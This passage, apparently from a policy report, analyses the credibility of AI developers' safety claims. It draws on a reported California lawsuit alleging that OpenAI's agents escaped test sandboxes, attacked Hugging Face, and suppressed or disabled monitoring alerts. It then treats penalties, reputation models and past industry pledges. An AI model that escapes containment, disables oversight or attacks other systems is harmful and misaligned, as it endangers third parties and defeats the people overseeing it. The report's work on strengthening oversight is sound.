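| OpenAI monitored its models robustly and kept tests under constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |
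| Its sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) were strong enough to stop models from doing damage outside | Agents escaped and attacked other organisations, and OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
| It used strict controls and appropriate safeguards throughout development | It removed protections from models during experiments and broke its own internal policies |

Some of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself. According to the state, the company admitted the figure of 80 and gave the account of how it learned about the attack. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. However, the 80 cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been minor.

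The attack is stronger evidence against the claim about monitoring than against the claim about sandboxes. Even a good sandbox can have an unknown flaw, but constant oversight should catch a long attack by hundreds of agents. As an invented example, suppose the chance that a company first hears about such an attack from the victim is 5% if it has the monitoring OpenAI described and 50% if its monitoring is poor. The likelihood ratio is then 0.1, so a regulator that had been 80% sure of the monitoring claim should lower its probability to 29%.

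Discoveries made after a safety claim need more care as evidence that the claim was misleading. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites two. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These findings show that OpenAI's monitoring had weaknesses in the autumn. To show that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading, the state would have to connect those weaknesses to the systems the company was using when it gave the assurances.

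OpenAI and the state also disagree about how surprising the attack was. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called it a "warning shot" that showed what capable agents could now do. The state calls it "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. If the state is right, OpenAI had less reason to trust its safeguards when it vouched for them.

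The complaint's title page cites two statutes, the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, but not SB 53. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a false statement. California argues that unsafe testing threatens a considerable number of people and that this harm outweighs the value of the tests. A court could therefore reject the claim about misleading statements and still order OpenAI to change how it tests models. If California won only on nuisance, regulators would learn little about whether OpenAI had been honest.

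In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California is seeking remedies that include court orders, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the orders would require monitoring systems and secure test environments.

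OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. OpenAI may look less careless if the whole industry has the problem, but that would not make a statement about constant oversight true. The improvements since July also do not show how good its oversight was before then.

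The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The complaint says the company responded to subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can brief investigators several times without handing over the records they want.

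Those records may be the most useful thing the lawsuit produces. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents, could lead to a fuller account of what happened. Internal messages could show what OpenAI's staff knew when the company gave its assurances, and so let a court judge an otherwise unverifiable claim. A settlement before trial might keep much of this material from the public.

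Other authorities are asking for evidence. Fifteen states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, Myrow reports. The FTC opened an industry-wide investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the FTC is investigating potential violations of consumer protection law and will subpoena other organisations later. The investigation does not establish that either company deceived anyone.

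In a newsletter six days after filing the lawsuit, Bonta repeated his claim that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety (The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). A regulator should not count this as new evidence, because it comes from the same source as the complaint.

### What the penalties can deter

With SB 53's maximum of $1 million and a 20% chance of detection and punishment, the expected penalty for a lie is

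0.2 × $1 million = $200,000

The law therefore deters only lies that would gain a developer less than $200,000. A model that earns $10 billion a year brings in that much in about ten minutes. Even if every lie were detected, the law would deter only those worth less than $1 million.

The same figures can go into Kartik's model. Suppose a developer loses $1 billion if the regulator's leniency is as far as possible from what the developer wants, and the largest possible lie carries an expected penalty of $200,000. Then k is 0.0002. With b at 0.25, developers would reveal the true safety of fewer than one in 2,000 AI models and make the highest claim for the rest.

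The total penalty could rise if a court counted many violations. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the two named OpenAI defendants could together owe $5,000 per violation. With a 20% chance of punishment, the expected penalty would be $1,000 per violation, so deterring a lie worth $200 million would take 200,000 violations. A count that high is possible. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading statements about pelvic mesh implants, because the company had made them in many separate communications. A developer could face a similar count if it repeated a false assurance to many customers, but not if it gave the assurance once, in a private meeting with a regulator.

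Taking back the gain from a lie may not be enough to deter it, even when combined with a fine. Suppose a court could recover everything a developer gained from a lie and also fine the developer $1 million. If the chance of punishment were 20%, a lie worth more than $250,000 would still pay on average, because the developer would keep the whole gain four times out of five.

Court orders can cost a developer far more than fines. Suppose an order to rebuild test environments would delay a model by two months, and each month of delay would cost the developer $100 million. A 20% chance of such an order would then have an expected cost of $40 million, which would deter many lies that the fines could not. But a judge designs such an order to prevent further harm, not to match the gain from a lie, so its deterrent effect is hard to predict.

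### Whether liability makes developers vaguer or quieter

A company that fears a lawsuit may replace "we monitor every agent" with "we use a range of monitoring measures". If careful developers hedge as much as careless ones, the regulator loses a way to tell them apart.

Suppose that making the precise claim is worth $5 million more to a developer than making the vague one. The precise claim later proves false for 10% of careful developers, through honest mistakes, and for 60% of careless ones. Assume also that every false claim comes to light. A careful developer makes the precise claim if

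0.1F < $5 million

where F is the penalty, and a careless one avoids it if

0.6F > $5 million

If the penalty is between about $8 million and $50 million, careful developers make the precise claim and careless ones hedge. Below that range both make the precise claim, and above it both hedge. If a good-faith exception excused nine in ten of the careful developers' mistakes but none of the careless developers' mistakes, the upper limit would rise to $500 million. An exception like the one in SB 53 can therefore make a claim more informative, if courts can tell a reasonable mistake from a careless one.

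With a penalty of only $1 million, a careful developer would expect to lose $100,000 or less by being precise. SB 53's fines are therefore too small to give it much reason to hedge, or to deter a valuable lie. Large suits under other laws, which have no equivalent exception for good faith, are more likely to make careful developers hedge.

A regulator can also discourage hedging by reading vague claims sceptically. In an extension of his model, Kartik lets developers make vague but true statements without penalty. The regulator assumes the worst that a statement allows, as it does with vague evidence, so no developer gains by being vague. This works in the model because developers are vague only when they have something to hide. If company lawyers make careful developers hedge too, the same scepticism penalises them unfairly.

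Liability may also punish companies for being open. NPR reports that the California lawsuit draws on incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, and the state's most striking figure came from the company. Suppose that publishing an incident raises the chance of a $100 million lawsuit from 10% to 50%. Publishing then costs the developer $40 million on average. A rival that doesn't count its failures has nothing to publish and may look safer.

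California is suing over the assurances and the testing, not over the disclosures. A developer that had never promised constant oversight would have given the state less to call misleading. OpenAI could not have kept the Hugging Face attack secret, because the victim knew about it first. A developer that hides an incident also risks a worse case if the incident comes out later, and some company managers disclose bad news early because they fear such lawsuits. These replies are weaker for incidents that only the developer knows about, which may include many of the 80.

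Compulsory reporting would take away developers' choice about whether to report. SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it counts a loss of control as critical only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk. An agent that escaped a test and only read files on someone else's server might fit neither category.

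A broader duty to report could come with a lower penalty for developers that report promptly, as in the earlier example of leniency for confession. The reduction should apply to the penalty for the incident, but not to the penalty for any false assurance the developer gave beforehand. Otherwise a developer could claim constant oversight, benefit from the claim, and then avoid the full penalty by reporting promptly when the oversight failed.

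## What a track record can and cannot make credible

A regulator that cannot prove in court that a developer broke a promise can still trust the developer less the next time it asks for permission. A track record is useful because it is evidence of whether a developer is careful, and because the developer loses something valuable by spoiling it. Patell and Guest describe both effects for states. A record of restraint may persuade rivals to believe a state's promises, and a state that values its reputation has a reason to keep them. But a developer may keep its word only to protect a reputation that it plans to exploit later.

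### What clean years and incidents show

Suppose that careful developers have a serious incident in 1% of years and careless ones in 10%. A clean year is then 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, times as likely for a careful developer as for a careless one. Five clean years have a likelihood ratio of

1.1⁵ ≈ 1.6

which raises a prior of 50% only to 62%. A single incident has a ratio of 0.1 and cuts the same prior to 9%. The difference arises because careless developers also get through most years without an incident. It would take 24 clean years to lift the regulator from 50% to above 90%, and about as many to make up for one incident. Nobody has built frontier models for nearly that long.

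Regulators should not count any clean years in which a developer's early models were too weak to do serious harm. Careful and careless developers would both have had clean records then, so those years have a likelihood ratio of 1.

Small failures are more common than disasters, so a regulator can learn more from one year's record of them than from a decade without a disaster. Suppose that careful developers have a minor failure, such as an agent exceeding its permissions, in 10% of months and careless ones in 30%. A year with one such month is then about 5 times as likely for a careful developer as for a careless one. A year with two is about 1.4 times as likely, and a year with three about 0.4 times as likely.

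Counts of published failures can mislead the regulator if developers differ in how well they look for failures. For example, if a careful developer has 10 failures a year and finds and publishes 90% of them, while a careless one has 30 and finds and publishes 20%, the careful developer reports nine and the careless one six. A developer that improved from careless to careful would see its published failures rise from six to nine even though its actual failures fell by two thirds.

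To correct for this, the regulator can divide each count by the share of failures that the developer finds and publishes, which here gives the true figures of 10 and 30. It can estimate that share by staging harmless failures and seeing how many the developer reports. It can also estimate the total number of failures by comparing two monitoring systems. Suppose the first finds eight failures and the second finds six, including four of the first system's eight. The second system caught half of what the first one found, so if it catches half of all failures, there were about 12. This estimate is too low if both systems tend to miss the same kinds of failure, as they might with a model that hides its actions.

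A regulator can compare developers more fairly using failures that outsiders discover, such as an attack reported by its victim, because these depend less on the developer's monitoring. The regulator should also adjust for scale, since a company that runs a million agents will have more failures than an equally careful one that runs a thousand.

### What a developer stands to lose

Let v be what the regulator's trust is worth to a developer each year, and δ the weight that the developer puts on next year compared with this one. If breaking a promise costs it that trust for good, it loses

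δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

and the promise is credible only if the developer would gain less than this by breaking it. With v at $500 million and δ at 0.9, the developer would resist any temptation up to $4.5 billion. With δ at 0.6, it would resist only up to $750 million.

δ depends partly on the interest rate, which the table assumes is 5%, but it may depend more on the chance that the regulator's trust will soon stop mattering to the developer. A developer might expect the race to build powerful AI to be decided soon. If it wins, it may no longer need the regulator's goodwill, and if it loses, it may have no frontier model to release.

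| Chance each year that trust stops mattering | δ | Largest temptation the developer resists |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 0.90 | $4.5 billion |
| 20% | 0.76 | $1.6 billion |
| 37% | 0.60 | $750 million |
| 70% | 0.29 | $200 million |

A regulator can't observe δ, but it can listen to what a company tells investors and staff. If executives say that the next two years will settle the race, the regulator should not expect concern about their later reputation to restrain them.

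The figures in the table also assume that the regulator always discovers a broken promise immediately. If it has only a 20% chance of finding out, the expected loss at a δ of 0.9 falls from $4.5 billion to $900 million. Delay reduces the loss proportionally more for an impatient developer. If the developer keeps the regulator's trust for two extra years, its loss falls to about $3.6 billion at a δ of 0.9 and to $270 million at 0.6.

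Reputation can make some promises credible even when no court could enforce them, but not a promise as loosely defined as OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power.

### Careless developers that behave well

The classic models of reputation come from a puzzle about chain stores. A chain has shops in many towns and faces a different potential rival in each, one after another. It could start a ruinous price war with the first few rivals to scare off the rest. The game theorist Reinhard Selten pointed out that this shouldn't work. In the last town the chain has nobody left to scare, so it would tolerate a rival. The rival in the second-to-last town can work this out, so fighting there would not scare anyone either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

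Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a small doubt reverses this conclusion. In their example, rivals think there is a 10% chance that the chain enjoys fighting, and each rival would gain as much from a peaceful entry as it would lose from a price war. An ordinary chain is then willing to fight every rival until only four remain, because giving in once would reveal that it is ordinary. Rivals therefore stay away until only three are left, so with 100 towns the first 97 never enter. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, similarly found that fighting early rivals can be profitable even when the fight itself loses money, because it deters later ones.

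A careless developer can build a reputation for care in the same way. Suppose a developer and a regulator both expect 20 more releases, and the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer is careful. The regulator permits a release only if it is at least 90% sure that the developer will take proper precautions for that release. A careful developer always takes them, while a careless one gains by skipping them. If the developer skips them, the regulator finds out and never permits another release.

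At the last release, a careless developer has no future permission to lose, so it skips the precautions. The regulator therefore permits that release only if it is at least 90% sure that the developer is careful. With two releases left, a careless developer has a reason to take them, and the regulator needs to be only 81% sure. With n releases left, the required confidence is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 50% when n is seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

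In this example, a careless developer takes every precaution for the first 13 releases and starts to take chances only when seven remain. The regulator is right to permit the first 13, because they are all safe. But it learns nothing from them about the developer's type, so the chance that the developer is careful is still 50% after the 13th release.

Joel Sobel's 1985 paper *A Theory of Credibility* describes an adviser who may be either a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The enemy gives honest advice on small matters to build credibility, and lies when a matter is important enough to be worth losing it.

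AI development could give a careless developer similar incentives, because the gain from breaking a promise is likely to grow as models become more valuable. Suppose this gain is $100 million in the first year and doubles annually until it reaches $6.4 billion in the seventh, where it stays, while trust is still worth $500 million a year. A careless developer with a δ of 0.9 keeps its promises for six years and breaks them in the seventh. One with a δ of 0.6 cares much less about the future but does the same, because waiting brings a much larger gain.

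A developer's compliance when little is at stake is therefore weak evidence of what it will do when a lot is at stake. The most informative part of its record is the promises it kept even though it would have gained by breaking them. Suppose 99% of careful developers and 97% of careless ones keep a minor promise, such as publishing a report on time. Ten such kept promises have a combined likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, even if they are independent. Now suppose breaking a major promise would bring in $5 billion, more than being trusted in future is worth to the developer, and 90% of careful developers and 20% of careless ones keep it anyway. That one kept promise has a likelihood ratio of 4.5.

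A run of kept minor promises still helps identify developers that are merely sloppy. Suppose a regulator initially thinks a developer has a 50% chance of being careful, 45% of being sloppy and 5% of being deceptive. Suppose also that careful and deceptive developers keep 99% of minor promises, while sloppy ones keep only 85% because they are badly organised. If the developer keeps 20 of them in a row, the chance that it is careful rises to 88%.

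But keeping minor promises could never raise that chance above 91%, because a deceptive developer keeps them as reliably as a careful one. Deceptive developers also make up a growing share of those that are not careful, rising from one in ten at the start to seven in ten among those that have kept 20 promises in a row. A regulator that relies on records will mostly avoid incompetent developers, but when it trusts the wrong one, that developer will probably have misled it deliberately.

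### Why a good reputation wears away

If the regulator is 99% sure that a developer is careful, one serious incident lowers that confidence only to 91%, which is still above the 90% threshold. The developer keeps its permissions, so the threat of losing them does little to stop it from skipping some precautions. Reputation is therefore weakest as a restraint on developers with excellent reputations, which are also the developers regulators are most likely to relax about.

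*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) shows that, under fairly general conditions, a player cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour it would rather avoid if others see only imperfect signs of what it does. The player occasionally cuts corners, bad signs gradually build up beyond what luck would explain, and observers eventually learn what type of player it is.

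A regulator may need a very long time to identify a careless developer if the signs are rare. Suppose a developer that cuts corners slightly has a 3% chance of a serious incident each year, instead of 1%. A regulator that started at even odds would need roughly 175 years of incident records to reach odds of 10 to 1 that the developer is careless. If it could observe something equally informative 50 times a year, for instance by testing whether the developer's monitoring catches staged failures, it would reach those odds in three or four years. The theorem therefore offers some reassurance about conduct that a regulator can measure often, but almost none about rare disasters.

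### New leaders, owners and rivals

Old evidence shows what a developer used to be like. Suppose that each year a careful developer has a 10% chance of becoming careless, and a careless one has the same chance of becoming careful. Even if a regulator were certain that a developer was careful five years ago, the chance that it is careful today would be only 66%.

Patell and Guest include such changes in a model of a state that promises restraint. Its rival refrains from attacking only if the chance that the state turns aggressive is smaller than the loss from a war divided by the loss from being dominated. The worse domination would be, the smaller the chance the rival can tolerate. Similarly, suppose a regulator needs to be 90% sure that a developer is careful. If it is 95% sure today, it can tolerate only about a 5% chance that the developer becomes careless while the permission lasts. Shorter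 permissions would help because they leave less time for the developer to change.

A company's reputation can survive a change of leaders. David Kreps argued in a 1990 book chapter, summarised in the study notes *Kreps (1990)* (2016), that a reputation can belong to a company's identity rather than to particular people. An owner who plans to retire next year still has a reason to keep promises if a buyer will pay more for a company with a good name. This incentive is weaker for a developer whose buyer wants only its chips and researchers, or for an executive whose pay does not depend on what happens after they leave.

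Changes that outsiders cannot see may even help to preserve a reputation. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* studies a long-lived player who may be secretly replaced by another. Observers can never be completely sure whom they face, so the player always has something to gain by behaving well. This doubt keeps a trusted developer from relaxing completely. It also means that a regulator should treat even an excellent record as out of date after a few years.

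Competition can change a developer's conduct even when its leadership stays the same. In a close race, a developer loses more by pausing, and its δ is lower because it expects the outcome to be settled sooner. A pause made while comfortably ahead is therefore weak evidence that the developer would pause in a close race. When a regulator records a kept promise, it should also note what the developer would have gained by breaking it, who was in charge and how close the nearest rival was.

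### Inspecting by record

Winston Harrington's 1988 paper *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* tried to explain why American firms mostly seemed to obey pollution rules even though officials rarely inspected them and fined them little. In the model, the regulator divides firms into two groups and inspects one more strictly. It moves firms caught breaking the rules into the strict group and lets them return only after they have complied. A firm in the strict group may obey even when the fines there are smaller than the cost of obeying, because obeying lets it return to the other group.

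In the earlier audit example, the regulator had to audit 40% of claims to deter lies worth $200 million. If ten developers make one claim each, that is four audits. Now suppose two of the developers have past violations, and the regulator audits both of them and a quarter of the other eight. It still does four audits, but two go to the developers it has most reason to doubt.

An audit rate of 25% deters the other eight only if exposure costs them $1.6 billion, $600 million more than the penalty in that example. Being in the strict group can make up the difference, for instance if slower approvals cost a developer $200 million a year for three years. But a developer that expects the race to end next year will not care much about slow approvals in the two years after that.

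Harrington's regulator also accepts that firms in the lenient group may go on breaking the rules. That may be tolerable when the violation is a small leak from a factory, but it is more dangerous with AI, because the lenient group could include a deceptive developer that has been waiting for a valuable enough opportunity. A regulator can use good records to reduce routine checks, but it should audit the most consequential claims more often as the stakes rise, even for developers that have never broken a rule.

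### Widening permission in stages

A regulator that doesn't trust a developer enough for a full release can allow a limited one. With L, the loss from a careless release, at nine times the benefit B, a full release requires 90% confidence. Suppose that restricting a model to vetted customers halves the benefit and cuts the loss by 90%. The threshold becomes

0.9B/(0.5B + 0.9B) ≈ 64%

so a developer that the regulator considers 80% likely to be careful would qualify for the limited release but not the full one.

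Good conduct during a limited release is weak evidence that a developer is careful, since a careless one will also behave well to get the next permission. The strength of this incentive depends on how fast the permissions grow. For example, a careless developer might value a dollar next year at 60 cents today (δ = 0.6), stand to gain $1 billion by cheating now, and hold a permission worth $500 million a year. If the possible gain from cheating doubles by next year, waiting a year is worth 0.6 × ($0.5 billion + $2 billion), or $1.5 billion, so the developer behaves for now. If the gain grows by only 5%, waiting is worth $930 million, so it cheats immediately.

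Slow growth thus leads some careless developers to reveal themselves while the harm they can do is still limited. It also holds back careful developers. The regulator doesn't fully control the pace, because a model's value inside the company can jump even if the number of customers stays the same, especially if the developer uses the model to build the next one.

### Regaining trust

The longer a regulator withdraws its trust after a broken promise, the more it deters trusted developers from breaking one, but the less reason it gives distrusted developers to behave well. Permanent distrust is the harshest penalty, but a developer that can never regain trust loses nothing by breaking its next promise. With v at $500 million and δ at 0.9, a trusted developer that breaks a promise risks $4.5 billion if the loss of trust is permanent and about $1.2 billion if it lasts three years. Under the three-year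 penalty, however, a developer that has just lost trust still has about $3.3 billion to gain from behaving well until trust is restored.

Regulators should not restore trust automatically after a fixed period, because three years without an incident are weak evidence. If an incident has cut a regulator's estimate that the developer is careful from 50% to 9%, those three years would raise it only to about 12%. An examination of the developer's repairs could raise the estimate much more. If 80% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones would pass, a pass raises the estimate from 9% to 44%, and a second, independent pass raises it to 86%. New leadership can also justify a reassessment, provided the new leaders have changed how the company works.

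Christopher Phelan's 2006 model of governments that betray public trust suggests that trust should usually recover slowly. The public can't see when a government's type changes, but continued good conduct gradually persuades it that a better government is more likely to be in charge.

### Users and journalists

Customers and the press also respond to a developer's record, and their response may harm the developer more than a regulator's fine would. Several recent papers study this with evolutionary game theory, which assumes that people tend to copy strategies that have succeeded. Their results come from equations and simulations with invented payoffs, so they show which conditions matter rather than how real companies behave.

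*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats a user's trust as a decision to check less often. Users and developers meet for ten rounds. Some users always check, some never do, and some check every round until they have seen three safe ones, then check only a quarter of the time. With a safe developer, users of the third kind average fewer than five checks, while those who always check make ten.

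In one paper's main example, a safe developer earns 3.5 units per round from each user who adopts its product. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from each user who never checks whether the product is safe, but an average of only 0.39 from each user who checks, because those users leave after the first round. Unsafe development is therefore more profitable only if more than about 89% of adopters never check. A minority of users who check can protect everyone else, but each user would rather leave the checking to others.

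The minority's survival depends largely on the cost of checking. In these simulations, a safe product is worth 4 units to a user, and the penalty for unsafe work is well below the extra cost of safety. When checking is cheap, developers settle on safe products. When it costs 0.5 units, safety rises and falls in cycles. When it costs 1 unit, users stop checking, developers exploit them, and users abandon the technology. Agents that learn by trial and error do better than agents that copy others, and with enough experimentation, 56% of developers still produce safe products when checking costs 2 units. Bashir and colleagues conclude that lasting safety with wide adoption requires affordable checking and a penalty larger than the extra cost of safety.

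Each developer in this model is either safe in all ten rounds or unsafe in all ten. None behaves well for three rounds and then exploits the users who have stopped checking, which is what Sobel's enemy would do. The results may therefore overstate how well users do when they check less after a good start.

Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, remove official penalties altogether, so a developer that cuts corners can lose only customers. Users may ignore the media, follow a careless outlet whose advice is no better than a coin toss, or pay for a careful one that is right with probability q. A developer earns 0.4 units when a user adopts its product. If all users follow the careful outlet, safety pays when

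(2q − 1) × 0.4 > the extra cost of safety

With an extra cost of 0.1, the outlet has to be right more than 62.5% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, safety is worthwhile as long as at least about a third of users follow the outlet.

Good reporting also tends to undermine itself. It makes products safer, so users stop paying for it and adopt every product. Unsafe developers then return, and good reporting becomes valuable again. In other cases the market never recovers. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting points, and 38.6% ended with only unsafe products and no users. The market did escape from that state in simulations where a few participants occasionally tried something new at random. The model covers harm only to a product's own users, so it has little bearing on a catastrophe whose victims never chose the product.

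Journalists also have their own interests. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, first assume that reporting on developers is always factual, and find that such reporting can replace official enforcement in their model. They then let media outlets choose whether to investigate. In one example, an outlet gains 1 unit of reputation by being right and loses 1 by being wrong, an investigation costs 0.5, and an outlet that skips it is wrong half the time. The outlet then does better by investigating only if more than half of users follow its recommendations. When outlets gain little from accuracy and lose little from mistakes, factual reporting collapses and unsafe development increases.

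Outlets in the model can investigate regulators instead of developers. If that reporting is factual, users, developers and regulators can all end up cooperating under a wide range of conditions, unless effective regulation is very expensive. Reporting on regulators may suit AI better than reporting on developers, because a journalist can find out whether a regulator audited a company or read its incident reports, but has little chance of finding out whether a model has hidden aims.

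## How well safety pledges have predicted conduct

Most AI developers' safety pledges date from 2023 or later, so the longest records of what companies do after making such pledges come from other industries. One of the most closely studied is the American chemical industry, which promised in 1989 to clean itself up.

### The chemical industry's pledge

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the chemical industry's main trade body, required every member to adopt a pledge called Responsible Care. The industry needed to repair its reputation. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

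Responsible Care listed ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. Its pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress every year. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one.

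In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the management researchers King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and predicted each facility's emissions from its size and the kind of chemicals it made. They classed a facility as dirty for its sector if it emitted more than predicted.

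About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990. Large, well-known and dirty companies were more likely to be members. King and Lenox's estimates imply that a company one standard deviation dirtier than average had roughly a 12% chance of being a member, compared with 6% for an otherwise similar company one standard deviation cleaner than average. Membership therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 0.5 as a sign of cleanliness. A regulator that thought the two kinds of company were equally common should have given a member only a one-in-three chance of being the clean kind.

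Members did not improve faster after joining either. Each year, their emissions relative to their sector improved by about 6% of a standard deviation less than those of non-members. A stricter test that followed each company over time also suggested slower improvement, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. King and Lenox also found that after the programme began, members' annual reductions in toxic emissions increased by about 2 percentage points, compared with about 11 for other companies.

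The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years, so the association could truthfully claim great progress. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the association's members were not leading that progress. Responsible Care may still have done some good. King and Lenox suggest that it could have drawn public attention to the companies that had not joined.

Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. The codes covered more than emissions, and the study did not measure accidents or workers' safety. But emissions were what had most worried the public, and the study measured them using data that few other industries have to publish.

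King and Lenox describe how a pledge like this can work as a "smoke screen". Without a common standard, companies respond to public pressure differently, and outsiders can learn something from the differences. Once all the companies adopt the same code, they look alike. A company with a poor record then gains the most from joining, because it can cite its membership when someone accuses it of negligence.

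### When companies follow through

The nuclear power industry did better with a similar programme. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge each company and have no stake in protecting it.

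Frontier AI developers are few, like nuclear operators, but they compete much harder, and no American regulator yet has general power to stop an unsafe release. Their pledges therefore lack two of the conditions that may have made the nuclear programme work.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when a commitment to self-regulate led to better compliance at American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

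The finding about threats makes sense if threats change who pledges. Careless companies that would not pledge voluntarily may do so to avoid punishment, so a pledge made under threat is weaker evidence of care. Close observation, by contrast, makes broken pledges easier to see. A regulator that wants informative pledges should therefore watch companies closely without pressing them to sign.

Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement based on deterrence. Their finding about poor compliers also means that a new pledge from a developer with a bad record is weaker evidence than the same pledge from one that has mostly complied. The developer with the bad record, however, has more reason to make the pledge.

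Responsible Care changed after the criticism. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced its codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited his work with Lenox for directly helping to improve the programme. The features he lists for successful programmes include clear and impartial evaluation, discipline backed by outside groups or the threat of regulation, and a forum for writing new rules.

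### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, the first major pledges AI companies had made to a government. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models with outside experts, and scored each of the 16 companies 1 or 0 on each one.

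The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they earned 8 of a possible 48 points (17%) and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found no public document from that company showing that it had done what it promised. The scores therefore measure what companies demonstrated, and a company that protected its weights well but kept the details secret could still score zero on that indicator. Suppose one company keeps 27 of 30 promises but documents only 15, while another keeps 18 and documents them all. The first scores 50% and the second 60%, even though the first kept more promises.

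The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues used only what companies published about themselves and excluded journalism and leaks, so the insiders' testimony about OpenAI's Superalignment team could not lower the company's score, even though it came before the study's cutoff of 31 December 2024.

Some zeros may not reflect any failure, because the same text applied to companies that train frontier models and to companies that mostly build products with other people's models and may have few weights to protect. The July version also covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company could release a weaker one without the pledge applying.

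Unlike King and Lenox, Wang and colleagues had no comparison group. Companies might have done much of the same testing and research without a pledge, so even a score of 100% would not show that signing had changed their conduct. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define compliance precisely, fit each company's role and require evidence that the public can check. For instance, six months after signing, companies could publicly report what they did and what they would have done anyway.

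These scores are now history, because the companies have released new models and rewritten many of their policies since 2024.

### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a more recent assessment, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. It assesses nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A+ to F in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most, and the institute averaged the grades.

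| Developer | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The small differences between overall grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

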